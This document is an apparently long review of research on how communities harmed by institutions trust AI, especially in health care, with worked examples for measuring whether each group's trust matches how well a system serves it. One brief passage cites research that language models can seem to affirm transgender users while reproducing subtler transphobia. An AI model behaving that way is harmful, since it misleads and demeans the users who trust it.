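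Among people of similar age, race, income and general trust in the health system, those who had experienced discrimination while seeking care had 0.66 times the odds of trusting their health system to use AI responsibly, and 0.57 times the odds of trusting it to protect them. If someone who hadn't experienced discrimination had a 40% chance of trusting the system to use AI responsibly, a similar person who had would have about a 31% chance. The true effect may be larger, because discrimination probably also lowers general trust in the health system, which was by far the strongest predictor of people's answers. It could also be smaller, since people who already distrust doctors may be quicker to see an ambiguous slight as discrimination.

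The finding about knowledge is weaker. The researchers measured knowledge with one true-or-false question about whether AI tools can recommend treatments to doctors. People who answered correctly were slightly more likely to trust their system's use of AI, but chance could explain the difference. *Patient perspectives about deployment of artificial intelligence decision support tools* reports a survey of 313 patients of a safety-net health system, which treats people who may be unable to pay. Patients who were more aware of AI saw more benefit in it. But a patient can start to see AI as useful without trusting the hospital more, and 82% of these patients still stressed the need for clinicians to oversee it.

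### Suspicion of the people behind the system

In interviews, people from harmed communities often direct their suspicion at whoever would use the AI. For *Designing with Medical Mistrust*, Baseman, Huda and Arriaga (2026) spoke to 16 residents of two subsidised apartment buildings in the southern United States. Nearly all were Black, and most were over 60 and had diabetes. The researchers had planned to use the Medical Mistrust Index, but dropped it in one building after a local organiser found its wording insensitive.

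Researchers asked residents to imagine an AI system that would help doctors treat diabetes. Residents' trust tended to depend on what the system was for and whether the people using it meant well. One said, "Anything a computer does, a man told it to do." Another believed that doctors are there to help and was "all for" health AI, while a third asked why someone who had been to medical school would need a computer.

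The residents also disagreed about whether mistrust of doctors was justified. Some blamed doctors for a relative's death or amputation, while others thought their neighbours wrongly blamed doctors for the results of patients' own neglect. Several said they worried less because they could always change doctors, but changing doctors within a hospital doesn't let a patient avoid an AI system that all its doctors use.

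For *Promise or Peril?*, Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington (2026) ran workshops with Black adults in a city in the southeastern United States and showed them a video of software that detects pain from a person's face. Several participants had struggled to get doctors to treat their pain, and one pointed out that even if the software worked, she would still have to rely on staff to give her medicine. Parker and colleagues conclude that some people distrust health AI because they would have to trust healthcare providers to use it fairly. In this case, the hospital could break a contract to relieve pain even if the software fulfilled its contract to detect it.

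Other people worry about where their data will go. Participants in *Where is this coming from?* (2026), a study of AI for pregnancy and birth information, feared that their data might reach child protective services, and better medical advice from the AI would not address that fear.

Guillemet and Korpan (2025), in *Beyond the blank slate*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, describe a preliminary survey of 58 Black women in the United States. The contrast between the women's views of the technology and of its users was striking:

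- 94% were impressed by what AI can do, and 81% thought it had many beneficial applications.
- 73% wanted to use it in their jobs.
- 45% thought that the people who create AI don't care about their community's well-being.
- 15% supported its use by law enforcement.
- 6% believed that organisations use AI ethically.

Women who reported harm from institutions were far more likely to mistrust AI, which fits the national finding about discrimination. But the researchers recruited the women through community and personal networks, and 6% of 58 is only three or four people. The five-point scale allowed neutral answers, so some of the other 94% may have been unsure. Without a comparison group, we can't tell from the survey whether Black women are more suspicious of these organisations than anyone else.

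*Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use* (Rinderknecht, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey that enrolled 230 people, of whom 199 finished. Of those who finished, 69.8% trusted the healthcare system to treat their medical information with respect, and 64.3% were comfortable with that information being used to build AI tools. However, 91% wanted to know if anyone used their information that way, and 83.4% thought they should be paid for it. The healthcare system doesn't normally give such notice, and Rinderknecht and colleagues note that dermatologists' photographs of patients can become training data without permission if the identifying details are removed.

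The sample probably leans towards trust, because Rinderknecht and colleagues recruited participants through an academic medical centre and a research database. About three-quarters had a university degree. Despite the paper's title, the results provide almost no evidence about two of the four communities, since only nine participants identified as Hispanic or Latino and four as Indigenous.

### Do people who mistrust doctors prefer algorithms?

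People who distrust the humans who use AI might welcome a system that replaces those humans. Earlier experiments found that people generally trust algorithms less than human experts, but paid little attention to people with reason to distrust the experts. In *Who Is Included in Human Perceptions of AI?*, Lee and Rich (2021) set out to study this group.

Lee and Rich recruited Black and white Americans online and measured their mistrust with the Group-Based Medical Mistrust Scale. A week later, the participants imagined sending photographs of their skin to a provider for cancer screening. Lee and Rich randomly assigned them to be told that the provider was either an AI or a physician, and described the training of both in the same words. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 7. After exclusions, 187 participants remained, 45% of them Black, and Lee and Rich divided them at the median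 mistrust score.

| Medical mistrust | Trust in the physician | Trust in the AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.78 | 4.98 | 0.80 |
| High | 5.01 | 4.66 | 0.35 |

Participants with low mistrust clearly trusted the physician more than the AI. Among those with high mistrust, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, and Lee and Rich concluded that this group found the two equally trustworthy. Fairness ratings followed the same pattern.

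Participants who strongly mistrusted doctors trusted the AI slightly less than other participants did, and trusted the physician much less. This narrowed the gap between their trust in the physician and their trust in the AI, but it doesn't mean that mistrust of doctors turned them towards AI.

It is also unclear whether the gap depends on mistrust. Based on Lee and Rich's standard errors, the true gap in the high-mistrust group could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9, which includes the low-mistrust group's 0.80. The two gaps differ by 0.45, with a standard error of about 0.36, so chance could easily have produced the difference. Lee and Rich also found no significant effect of race on how people rated the AI relative to the physician.

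Parker and colleagues and Baseman and colleagues later overstate this result, describing it as evidence that Black people with high medical mistrust find health AI as *untrustworthy* as human providers. The high-mistrust group's average ratings were above the midpoint of 4 for both, so its members leaned towards trust, and 27% of them were white.

Lee and Rich's interviews with 21 people, 15 of them Black, may be more informative. Six interviewees, half of them Black, thought that AI couldn't be biased. Another six, all Black with medium or high mistrust, worried about bias before anyone had raised it. Several of them wanted to know how accurate the system was on darker skin, which would show whether it worked for them. A white man with low mistrust said he hadn't thought of that question.

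A larger experiment tests more directly whether mistrust of hospitals pushes people towards AI. For *Diverse patients' attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence (AI) in diagnosis* (2023), Robertson, Woods and colleagues asked 2,675 US adults in early 2021 to imagine that they might have leukaemia or sleep apnoea. Respondents chose between a specialist doctor and a clinic where an AI would do the analysis. After weighting to match the population, 52.9% chose the doctor.

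Respondents also rated their trust in hospitals and in AI companies on an 11-point scale. Each extra point of trust in hospitals lowered the odds of choosing the AI by about 5%, though this could be due to chance. Each extra point of trust in AI companies raised the odds by 29%. So people who distrusted hospitals were not much more likely to choose the AI unless they also trusted the companies that make it.

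### Black participants' more positive views of AI

University of Michigan researchers found that not every community harmed by institutions views AI more negatively than other people do, so institutional harm doesn't simply make people distrust AI. Haimson (2025), in *Transgender, nonbinary and disabled people more likely to view AI negatively*, describes their survey, which combined a nationally representative US sample with extra transgender, nonbinary, disabled and minority participants, for a total of 742 people (UMSI News, *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence*, 2025). The researchers asked for people's general opinion of AI, including how much it would benefit them at home or at work and how likely they were to use it in future.

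Nonbinary participants had the most negative attitudes toward AI. Transgender participants were more negative than cisgender ones, women more than men, and disabled participants more than non-disabled ones, especially if they were neurodivergent or had a mental health condition. But Black participants were more positive than white participants.

A group can view AI more negatively than others do without being hostile to it. ThumbWind's *AI Attitudes Study Shows Stark Divide Among Marginalized Groups* (2025), a local news report, gives average scores on a seven-point scale of 3.84 for nonbinary participants, 4.12 for transgender participants, 4.96 for women and 5.32 for men. If those figures are right, nonbinary and transgender participants were close to neutral on average.

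Other studies have found both more negative and more trusting attitudes toward AI in these communities. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of how LGBTQ+ people use chatbots for advice, cites a study in which nonbinary and transgender people were more negative about AI. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), which examined the metaphors Americans use for AI, non-white participants trusted AI more than white participants did and were more willing to adopt it. Non-white participants more often compared AI to a genie or a god, while white participants more often compared it to a search engine.

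Haimson suggests that the result may reflect a pragmatic or hopeful openness to technology, and he doesn't take it as a sign that AI is working well for Black communities. His suggestion is a reasonable guess, but the survey didn't test it.

### Hope of escaping biased doctors

One explanation is that people who expect doctors to be biased hope a machine will be fairer. Some of Parker and colleagues' participants said this. One man thought he would have "better chances" with AI than with a white doctor, even after a workshop discussion of how poor data produces biased AI. Another wanted AI as "something to check the doc".

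Believing that AI is fairer isn't enough to make most people prefer it. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* found that the public strongly prefers human professionals to make medical decisions, even though it thinks they are more likely than AI to make culturally biased ones. Participants in *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed* also expected AI to be more impartial when allocating things between people, but most still preferred a human.

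Robertson and colleagues came closest to testing the explanation. They told a random half of their respondents that human physicians can be biased by racial stereotypes, and that designers had carefully tested the AI to ensure it was unbiased. If Black patients wanted to avoid biased doctors, this should have made the AI more attractive to them. Their odds of choosing it rose by 17%, but the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be anything from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 70%. The test also depends on respondents believing the assurance, and people with reason to distrust the medical system may not have believed it.

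A Pew Research Center survey about hiring, reported by the news outlet Capital B, is clearer evidence against the explanation. Among people who see racial bias in hiring as a problem, 47% of Black respondents thought AI would help, compared with 54% of white and 64% of Asian respondents. Black respondents were also the most likely to expect AI to make things worse. Many Black Americans do hope that AI will be fairer than people, but by this measure they are less hopeful than others.

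Hope of escape also doesn't explain why transgender and disabled people are more negative about AI, since they often have their own reasons to mistrust doctors. In The Advocate's *Can queer and trans folks trust AI?*, Haimson suggests that nonbinary people object to a technology that works by sorting everything into categories. He adds that many multiracial participants also had reservations, which fits this explanation. Transgender people also have direct experience of being misclassified by facial recognition. But Guillemet and Korpan point out that facial recognition makes more errors on Black women as well, so experience of AI's mistakes can't fully explain the difference.

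### Different objects of trust

Answers also depend on what researchers ask. Black respondents tend to be more positive than white respondents about AI in general, but more worried about what AI will do to people like them. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), which reviews earlier surveys, cites one in which Black respondents were more concerned that AI would increase discrimination based on health risks.

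| Source | What people judged | Black respondents compared with white respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Haimson | AI in general | More positive |
| Robertson and colleagues | AI companies | More trusting (57% against 49%) |
| Robertson and colleagues | An AI clinic instead of a specialist | Less likely to choose it, after adjustment for trust |
| *Patients’ Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* | Their own health system's use of AI | No less trusting, after adjustment for trust and discrimination |
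| Capital B | Whether AI would reduce bias in hiring | Less hopeful |
| *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* | Whether AI would increase health-related discrimination | More concerned |

The adjustments matter in both health studies. Before Robertson and colleagues accounted for trust, Black respondents had 0.84 times the odds of white respondents of choosing the AI clinic, a difference that could be due to chance. The figure fell to 0.73 when they compared people with equal trust in their doctors, hospitals and AI companies. Black respondents trusted AI companies more on average, so the adjustment removed an influence that had drawn them towards the AI. In the national survey, the researchers compared Black and white people with the same general trust in the health system and the same experience of discrimination. This comparison leaves out the main ways we would expect institutional harm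 to lower trust.

This explanation fits the results better than hope of escape does. It also explains how the Brookings respondents could be so impressed by AI yet so doubtful of the organisations using it. It isn't proven, because the rows of the table come from different people in different years. A stronger test would be to ask the same Black and white respondents about the technology, the company that makes it and their own hospital.

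Race is also only a rough guide to who has been harmed. In the liver cancer survey by Al-Hasan and colleagues, only 12.2% of Black patients said doctors had treated them poorly or unfairly because of their race. If personal experience matters as much as the national survey suggests, the average for Black respondents combines people with different reasons for trust or distrust. That average could be positive even if the people hospitals had treated worst were deeply suspicious.

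### Who takes part in the surveys

Some of the optimism in these studies may come from how researchers recruited participants. Parker and colleagues, who work at Google, recruited 18 people from a pool of people who had agreed to hear about Google's research. Participants had to be interested in racial health equity, and most already used AI regularly. Before the workshops, 11 of the 18 (61%) expected AI in medicine to improve patients' health, compared with 38% in a national survey. Parker and colleagues sensibly draw no statistical conclusions from this comparison, since their sample was small and the national survey was two years older.

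Online panels can have the same problem on a larger scale. For Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024*, researchers put the same questions to a nationally representative sample and to users of Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies. The Prolific users saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences. People who take paid surveys online may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education.

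Sampling could therefore exaggerate how positive Black Americans are about AI. It is a less convincing explanation of the whole Michigan result, because the same survey found Black participants more positive and transgender participants more negative. Recruitment would have had to select unusually enthusiastic people among Black participants but not among transgender participants. That is possible, since the researchers deliberately added participants from minority groups, but there is no particular reason to expect it.

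### Indigenous peoples, migrants and people outside the United States

Most of this evidence is about Black Americans and health care, and there is little evidence about nearly all other groups. The largest Indigenous sample in these studies is the 350 Native Americans surveyed by Robertson and colleagues. The Native American respondents' odds of choosing the AI clinic were 1.37 times those of white respondents, yet they were the group least likely to trust AI companies. Robertson and colleagues call the result a puzzle and note that these respondents were older and more conservative than Native Americans in general.

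The same respondents were more likely to choose the AI after learning that drug companies and insurers didn't influence it, which might be a clue about what they distrust. The result could also be a fluke, because Robertson and colleagues tested eight features of the scenario in each of five racial groups, and 40 such tests would produce about two significant results by chance.

The large international surveys of attitudes toward AI weren't designed to study harmed communities. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Patients generally supported AI but wanted doctors to lead decisions. The hospitals surveyed whoever was available and willing, so people who avoid hospitals because they mistrust them had little chance of taking part.

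*Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025) surveyed Africans with professional or educational interests, who are not a harmed community in the sense used here. One question asked how far they would trust an AI system in a national hospital to treat a relative's life-threatening disease. The paper also notes that some research ethics protocols in southern Africa require a community's consent before an individual's. Where people expect the community to consent first, asking each person whether they trust a system may miss the question that matters most to them.

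American findings may not carry over to migrants or welfare claimants in other countries. A Dutch parent whom the tax authority wrongly accused of fraud has a grievance against a particular agency, and she usually still has to deal with it. We don't know whether she also distrusts AI in her hospital, and we can't find out from surveys of American patients.

### Attitudes without evidence of how the systems performed

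None of these researchers measured whether an AI system served the people whose attitudes they recorded. In the national survey, respondents judged their own health systems, but the researchers didn't examine what AI those systems used or how well it worked for each respondent. A respondent with low trust might have been treated at a hospital whose software underestimated the severity of her illness, or at one whose software was excellent.

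Experiments can show whether trust responds to evidence. In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) presented 3,000 US adults with different scenarios. People were more likely to trust an AI that performed better, that regulators had approved or that used representative data. This is encouraging because trust is warranted only if it would change with the system's quality. But the researchers supplied these facts, so respondents didn't have to decide whether to believe a hospital's claims about its AI, as real patients do.

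People can also trust a system without noticing that it treats them badly. *I had nobody to turn to* cites research showing that language models can seem to affirm transgender people while reproducing subtler forms of transphobia. A user might give such a chatbot a high trust score because its faults are hard to see.

Baseman and colleagues cite evidence that current software for recognising diabetic foot ulcers works less well on people of colour, and suggest that a protective response to it may be beneficial. A resident might well be right to refuse that software, but would be wrong to refuse a better version for the same reasons. The skin cancer AI in Lee and Rich's experiment was fictional, so nobody can say whether an average trust rating of 4.66 out of 7 was too high or too low.

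## Measuring warranted trust group by group

To judge whether a group trusts a system too much or too little, an evaluator has to compare the group's trust with how well the system serves that group.

Suppose that at the hospital with the triage tool, 80% of patients in one community accept the tool's ranking and 60% in another do. Suppose also that experienced clinicians review 100 cases from each community and decide which rankings were right.

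| Out of 100 cases | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rankings that were right | 90 | 70 |
| Right rankings that patients accepted | 72 | 56 |
| Wrong rankings that patients accepted | 8 | 4 |
| All rankings that patients accepted (raw trust) | 80 | 60 |

### The gap between trust and trustworthiness

A calibration gap is trust minus trustworthiness, so a positive gap means too much trust and a negative gap means too little. If acceptance measures trust and accuracy measures trustworthiness, the gap is 80 − 90 = −10 points for group A and 60 − 70 = −10 points for group B. Group B accepts the tool less often than group A does, but the tool is also less accurate for group B, so both groups trust it slightly too little, by the same amount.

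The hospital would miss this if it compared both groups with the tool's overall accuracy (160 correct rankings out of 200, or 80%). Group A would then have a gap of zero and look perfectly calibrated. Group B would look 20 points short, and the hospital would in effect fault group B's patients for the tool's poor performance for them.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, found a related fault in their own chatbot, which estimates its user's trust and its own trustworthiness during a conversation and warns when the gap passes a threshold. Its estimate of its own trustworthiness started from a general benchmark, not from evidence about the user's task.

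A fixed standard has the same weakness. Beltrão and colleagues suggest treating an average score between 2.31 and 3.60 on their five-point scale as adequate trust. They derived this range from the words people chose to describe their own trust, and offer it only as a first guide to interpretation. But the adequate range would be the same for two communities even if police facial recognition misidentified members of one five times as often as members of the other.

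Acceptance is also an imperfect stand-in for trust in this calculation. A patient who thinks the tool is right 90% of the time, and has no better option, should accept its ranking every time rather than 90% of the time. The evaluator would do better to ask patients how many out of 100 people like them the tool would rank correctly, and compare their answers with the true figure. The evaluator should then look at each patient's gap as well as the average. If half of group B answered 50 and the other half answered 90, the average answer would match the true figure even though every patient was wrong by 20 points.

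### Accepting right advice and accepting wrong advice

The two groups have the same gap, but Group A accepts wrong rankings far more often. Both groups accept 80% of right rankings (72 of 90 in Group A and 56 of 70 in Group B). Group A also accepts 80% of wrong rankings (8 of 10), while Group B accepts only 13% (4 of 30).

Group A's patients are just as likely to accept a ranking when it is wrong as when it is right. Group B's patients recognise most of the tool's mistakes, perhaps because they notice when it has ignored a symptom. If we count accepting a right ranking or refusing a wrong one as a good decision, group A makes 74 good decisions and group B, despite its lower raw trust, makes 82.

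*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) describes a more detailed version of this comparison that researchers often use to study AI advice. People answer a question, see the AI's answer and then answer again. "Relative AI reliance" is how often people who began with a wrong answer correct it when the AI is right. "Relative self-reliance" is how often people who began with a right answer keep it when the AI is wrong. These measures suit nurses better than patients, who may have no view of their own about where they belong in the queue.

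An evaluator needs to measure how often people accept right advice as well as how often they reject wrong advice, because someone who refuses all advice never accepts anything wrong. In one experiment on judgements about art that Liu reanalysed, the participants who coped best with misleading advice tended to do worse when the AI was right. If group B refused the tool completely, its patients would avoid 30 wrong rankings but lose 70 right ones.

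The direction of each mistake also matters, because a patient has little reason to object if the tool wrongly moves her up the queue. If all four wrong rankings that group B accepted were of this kind, its patients caught every mistake that could have harmed them, though other patients may have waited longer as a result.

### What a campaign to raise trust would do

Suppose the hospital runs a campaign that raises group B's acceptance from 60% to 80%. Group B's patients had refused only 14 right rankings, so even if they now accept every right ranking, 6 of the 20 additional acceptances must be wrong. If the campaign instead persuades them to accept 80% of right and wrong rankings alike, as group A does, they will accept 56 right rankings and 24 wrong ones. They were already accepting 56 right ones, so all 20 additional acceptances would be wrong.

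| Group B | Right rankings accepted | Wrong rankings accepted | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campaign | 56 | 4 | 82 |
| After it, at best | 70 | 10 | 90 |
| After it, accepting 80% of everything | 56 | 24 | 62 |

Even the best case may not be an improvement. It removes 14 needless refusals and adds 6 wrong acceptances, so it helps only if a wrong acceptance does less than about 2.3 times (14 ÷ 6) as much harm as a needless refusal. A needless refusal might make a patient wait twenty minutes for a nurse, while a wrong acceptance might leave a heart attack untreated.

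### Changing the system and measuring trust again

Neither the gap nor the acceptance rates show what caused people's trust. Trust is warranted only if it would change with the system's trustworthiness, and Jacovi and colleagues propose testing this directly:

1. Measure how much people trust the system.
2. Change how trustworthy the system really is, for example by handicapping it, improving it or replacing it with a version that is always right.
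3. Measure trust again.

Suppose the triage tool's accuracy falls by 30 points for each group. The more a group's trust falls in response, the more of that trust was warranted.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% → 60% | 70% → 40% |
| Acceptance | 80% → 77% | 60% → 36% |
| Calibration gap | −10 → +17 points | −10 → −4 points |
| Fall in acceptance for each 10-point fall in accuracy | 1 point | 8 points |

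Group A's acceptance hardly changed, so most of its trust must have rested on something other than the tool's accuracy, such as the hospital's reputation. Group B's trust closely followed the tool's accuracy. The groups began with identical gaps, so the hospital could not have used them to predict that group A would end up trusting the tool far too much.

Acceptance can also change for unrelated reasons, such as a news story about AI. Some patients should keep the original tool during the test so the evaluator can subtract any change that would have happened anyway.

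People can respond to a change only if they can detect it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, came close to running the change test, but they gave different people assistants of different quality instead of changing one assistant partway through. Participants answered hard questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. Depending on the participant, the AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation measured how much participants relied on it by then.

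Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation relied on the always-right AI 67% of the time and on the always-wrong AI 21%. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues concluded that the two AIs were equally persuasive. Reliance started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

A patient rarely finds out whether her place in the queue was right, so she is more like the participants who got no feedback. If group A's acceptance barely changes, its patients may be trusting blindly, or the hospital may have given them no way to notice that the tool had become worse. An evaluator could separate these explanations by running the test twice, once with the information patients normally get and once with reliable feedback. If acceptance rises and falls with accuracy only when patients get feedback, the hospital needs to give them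 better information from a source they believe.

Measuring distrust also requires testing whether it falls when the system improves, because a community might stop accepting a tool soon after it gets worse but not accept it again after engineers repair it.

### Tests that don't put patients at risk

No hospital should secretly make its triage tool worse to see whether patients notice. Some patients would wait too long for care. In a community that researchers have already deceived, the experiment would also repeat the kind of harm that made people distrustful.

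Researchers can instead use simulations in which participants decide whether to accept a tool's rankings of imaginary patients, and the tool's accuracy changes partway through. These simulations endanger no one, but that also weakens them as a test of trust, which requires having something to lose. Jacovi and colleagues therefore recommend tasks that take real effort and in which mistakes matter. Researchers can pay participants for good decisions, but losing a small bonus is far less serious than waiting hours for care during a heart attack.

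A simulation also has to last long enough to show how people adapt. Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which the quality of the AI's help suddenly dropped. Players' performance fell sharply and then partly recovered as they adapted, so a single measurement straight after the change would have missed the recovery. The data cover only ten trials after the change, too few to show whether players would have recovered completely.

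Hospitals can ethically run the test on real patients by improving the tool. If a hospital network has a better version ready, it could install that version at some sites a few months early and compare how acceptance changes there and at the other sites. For example, if group B's acceptance rises by 10 points at the upgraded sites and by 4 points elsewhere, the upgrade probably accounts for about 6 points. This tests whether distrust of the tool responds to improvement, which is often what a hospital most wants to know.

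Ordinary software updates offer another opportunity, because they sometimes unintentionally make a system worse for some people. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research showing that users often keep trusting a system after an update has reduced its performance. It also cites evidence that telling users about an update can help repair their trust after a failure. In a test that uses updates, trust might therefore rise because of the announcement rather than the improvement. The evaluator would need to know how the update changed accuracy for each group, and ideally would compare it with an update that had a similar announcement but changed little.

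### How good could the decisions have been?

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that judging people by whether they accept right advice and refuse wrong advice leads to contradictions. People with AI help often do better than they would alone but worse than the AI would alone, which suggests that they should have followed it more. Yet researchers often find that most mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should have followed it less. By this standard, accepting wrong advice is also a failure even if nothing people could see would have revealed the mistake.

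Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. They define reliance as how often people follow the AI when it disagrees with their own judgement, because following it makes no difference when the two agree.

Suppose that a nurse also judges whether each of the 100 patients in group B is urgent, without seeing the tool's answer, and a doctor then chooses between the two judgements. The nurse and the tool are both right about 40 patients and both wrong about 10. They disagree about the other 50:

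- 30 of these patients have typical symptoms. The tool is right about 25 of them and the nurse about 5.
- 20 have unusual symptoms. The tool is right about 5 of them and the nurse about 15.

The doctor would make the right decision for 70 patients if she always followed the tool, and for 60 if she always followed the nurse. The higher figure is the baseline, which any useful combination of person and AI should beat. The ideal doctor follows the tool for typical symptoms and the nurse for unusual ones, which gives the benchmark of 40 + 25 + 15 = 80 right decisions. She follows the tool in 30 of the 50 disagreements, so the best level of reliance is 60%.

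A doctor who followed the tool in 30 disagreements chosen at random would have the right level of reliance, but would be right about only 66 patients on average. Guo and colleagues call the 14 missing correct decisions "discrimination loss", meaning a failure to distinguish cases where the AI is better from those where the person is better. The term does not refer to unfair treatment.

If another doctor followed the tool in 40 disagreements chosen at random, she would make the right decision for 68 patients. The best anyone could do while following the tool that often is 75. She makes 12 fewer right decisions than the benchmark, of which 5 are "reliance loss", caused by following the tool too often, and 7 are discrimination loss. Although she relies on the tool too much, she does slightly better than the doctor whose level of reliance is perfect.

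Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI. They followed the AI too often, as the original researchers suspected, but this hurt their performance only slightly. Most of the harm came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by considering their opinions.

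When a system serves communities differently, each group needs its own baseline and benchmark, because the best level of reliance for group B will usually be wrong for group A. The calculation also needs a score for each outcome, so that missing an emergency can count as worse than an unnecessary wait. The calculation depends on knowing the right answer and agreeing on what counts as a good outcome, and Benk and Sokol (2026) object in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that neither is possible for many real decisions.

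### Blaming people for what nobody told them

Researchers can't fairly call a decision bad if the person making it lacked the information to find a better one. For example, someone who brings an umbrella because of a forecast hasn't decided badly just because it stays dry (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*).

Hullman and colleagues say participants need to know what choices they have, what might turn out to be true, how the researchers will score them, and enough about the AI to work out how likely it is to be right in each case. They examined 46 experiments on AI-assisted decisions, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, researchers concluded that participants had made mistakes, such as relying on the AI too much or too little. Only 10 of those 39 experiments had at least one version that gave participants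 enough information to find the best decision.

This matters more when participants come from communities that institutions have harmed. If researchers don't tell participants how accurate a tool is for different groups, participants have to use what they already believe. A participant from group B who expects the tool to be worse for people like her will refuse it more often. Researchers who score her against the tool's overall accuracy of 80% will record that she relied on it too little, even though her expectation was correct. Hullman and colleagues point out that participants in such experiments can do well only if their prior beliefs happen to match the researchers'.

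Researchers can avoid the problem by telling participants how accurate the tool is for each group, or by asking participants what they already believe and accounting for those beliefs in the analysis. Without either step, an experiment can't show that people were wrong to be cautious, though it can still show that one way of presenting advice leads to more right answers than another.

### Does showing limitations or uncertainty help?

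Two experiments from 2026 suggest that getting people to trust a system more appropriately by displaying its limitations is harder than developers often hope.

In Ventura and colleagues' experiment, people rated an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions after one of five introductions. Some saw examples of confident predictions, some saw unconfident ones and some saw both. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the AI's prediction. Only this warning reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's performance, and the effect was small and depended on how the researchers measured performance. Ratings didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising given Jones and colleagues' results, because participants never learned the correct diagnoses.

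Participants saw different sets of lesions, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than others. The set a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their ratings of individual predictions were, compared with about 3% for the introduction. Ventura and colleagues think people noticed how good the predictions were. But some of this variation would appear even if nobody had noticed. If everyone had given every prediction a trust rating of 70%, people would look perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI was 70% accurate and 20 points too cautious on a set where it was 90% accurate. The set explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves, which is better evidence of how much people noticed.

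In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested three ways of showing a chatbot's uncertainty. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with the chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong.

| What participants saw | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
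| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each step in the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| A score for each word, shown by highlighting | 89% | 57% | 65% |

Highlighting uncertain words increased agreement with right and wrong answers by about 6 points each, so people trusted more answers but were no better at choosing which to trust. None of the displays significantly changed the number of right answers. Scoring each step made people check less for themselves. They opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%.

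The displays may have failed because the information in them was poor. Villavicencio and colleagues used the chatbot's own estimates of its uncertainty, and they note that chatbots are often overconfident even when they are wrong. Displays with more accurate estimates might have worked better.

Better calibration also doesn't guarantee better decisions. In another experiment that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial on logical reasoning made people better at judging their own performance, but they did no better when the AI misled them.

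Neither 2026 team set out to study communities harmed by institutions. Two-thirds of Ventura and colleagues' participants had a degree, and Villavicencio and colleagues required one. People who suspect a hospital's motives might read its warning about a tool's limitations as welcome honesty or as an attempt to avoid blame, and we can't tell which from these experiments.

### When people can't refuse

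When patients can't ask for a nurse instead, their acceptance of the tool is not evidence that they trust it. The evaluator can still ask them how many out of 100 people like them the tool ranks correctly, and compare their answers with the actual number.

People may not answer honestly or carefully, but a well-chosen payment can help. Hullman and colleagues recommend proper scoring rules, under which people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. One such rule gives a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the ranking is right and 0 if it is wrong. A patient who thinks there is a 70% chance that a ranking is right expects a penalty of 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.25 if she says 50% or 90%. Asking for probabilities may also help people show what they know. Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of an experiment on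 predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested found that participants did better giving a probability than answering yes or no.

Appeals can also reveal distrust. Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide whose payments to stop, and a later review finds that 50 of its 200 decisions about one community were wrong. Claimants appealed against 40% of the wrong decisions (20 of 50) and 10% of the right ones (15 of 150). They could evidently tell some of the wrong decisions from the right ones, much as group B did in the hospital.

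A low appeal rate is hard to interpret. Claimants may trust the agency, or they may not know that they can appeal, lack the time, or fear that the agency will punish them for it. The evaluator has to ask people why they didn't appeal. Other protective behaviour raises the same difficulty. Patients who distrust a hospital may withhold information from it or travel to another one, and those who stay away altogether will be missing from its records.

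### Privacy and fair treatment

Accuracy is only one contract, and some others can't be checked one case at a time. Jacovi and colleagues give privacy as an example. A hospital may give a patient the right place in the queue and still pass her records to an insurer. Comparing how often she accepts right and wrong rankings would not measure how much she trusts the hospital to protect her privacy.

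The evaluator needs a different measure of trustworthiness for this contract, such as an independent check of who opened patients' records and where the hospital sent them. The evaluator can then ask patients how many records out of 100 they think the hospital shares without permission. If the check finds 3 and group B's average answer is 20, group B distrusts the hospital too much on this point, as far as the check can establish. For a change test, the hospital could stop a data-sharing arrangement, have an outside body confirm this, and see whether patients' answers change.

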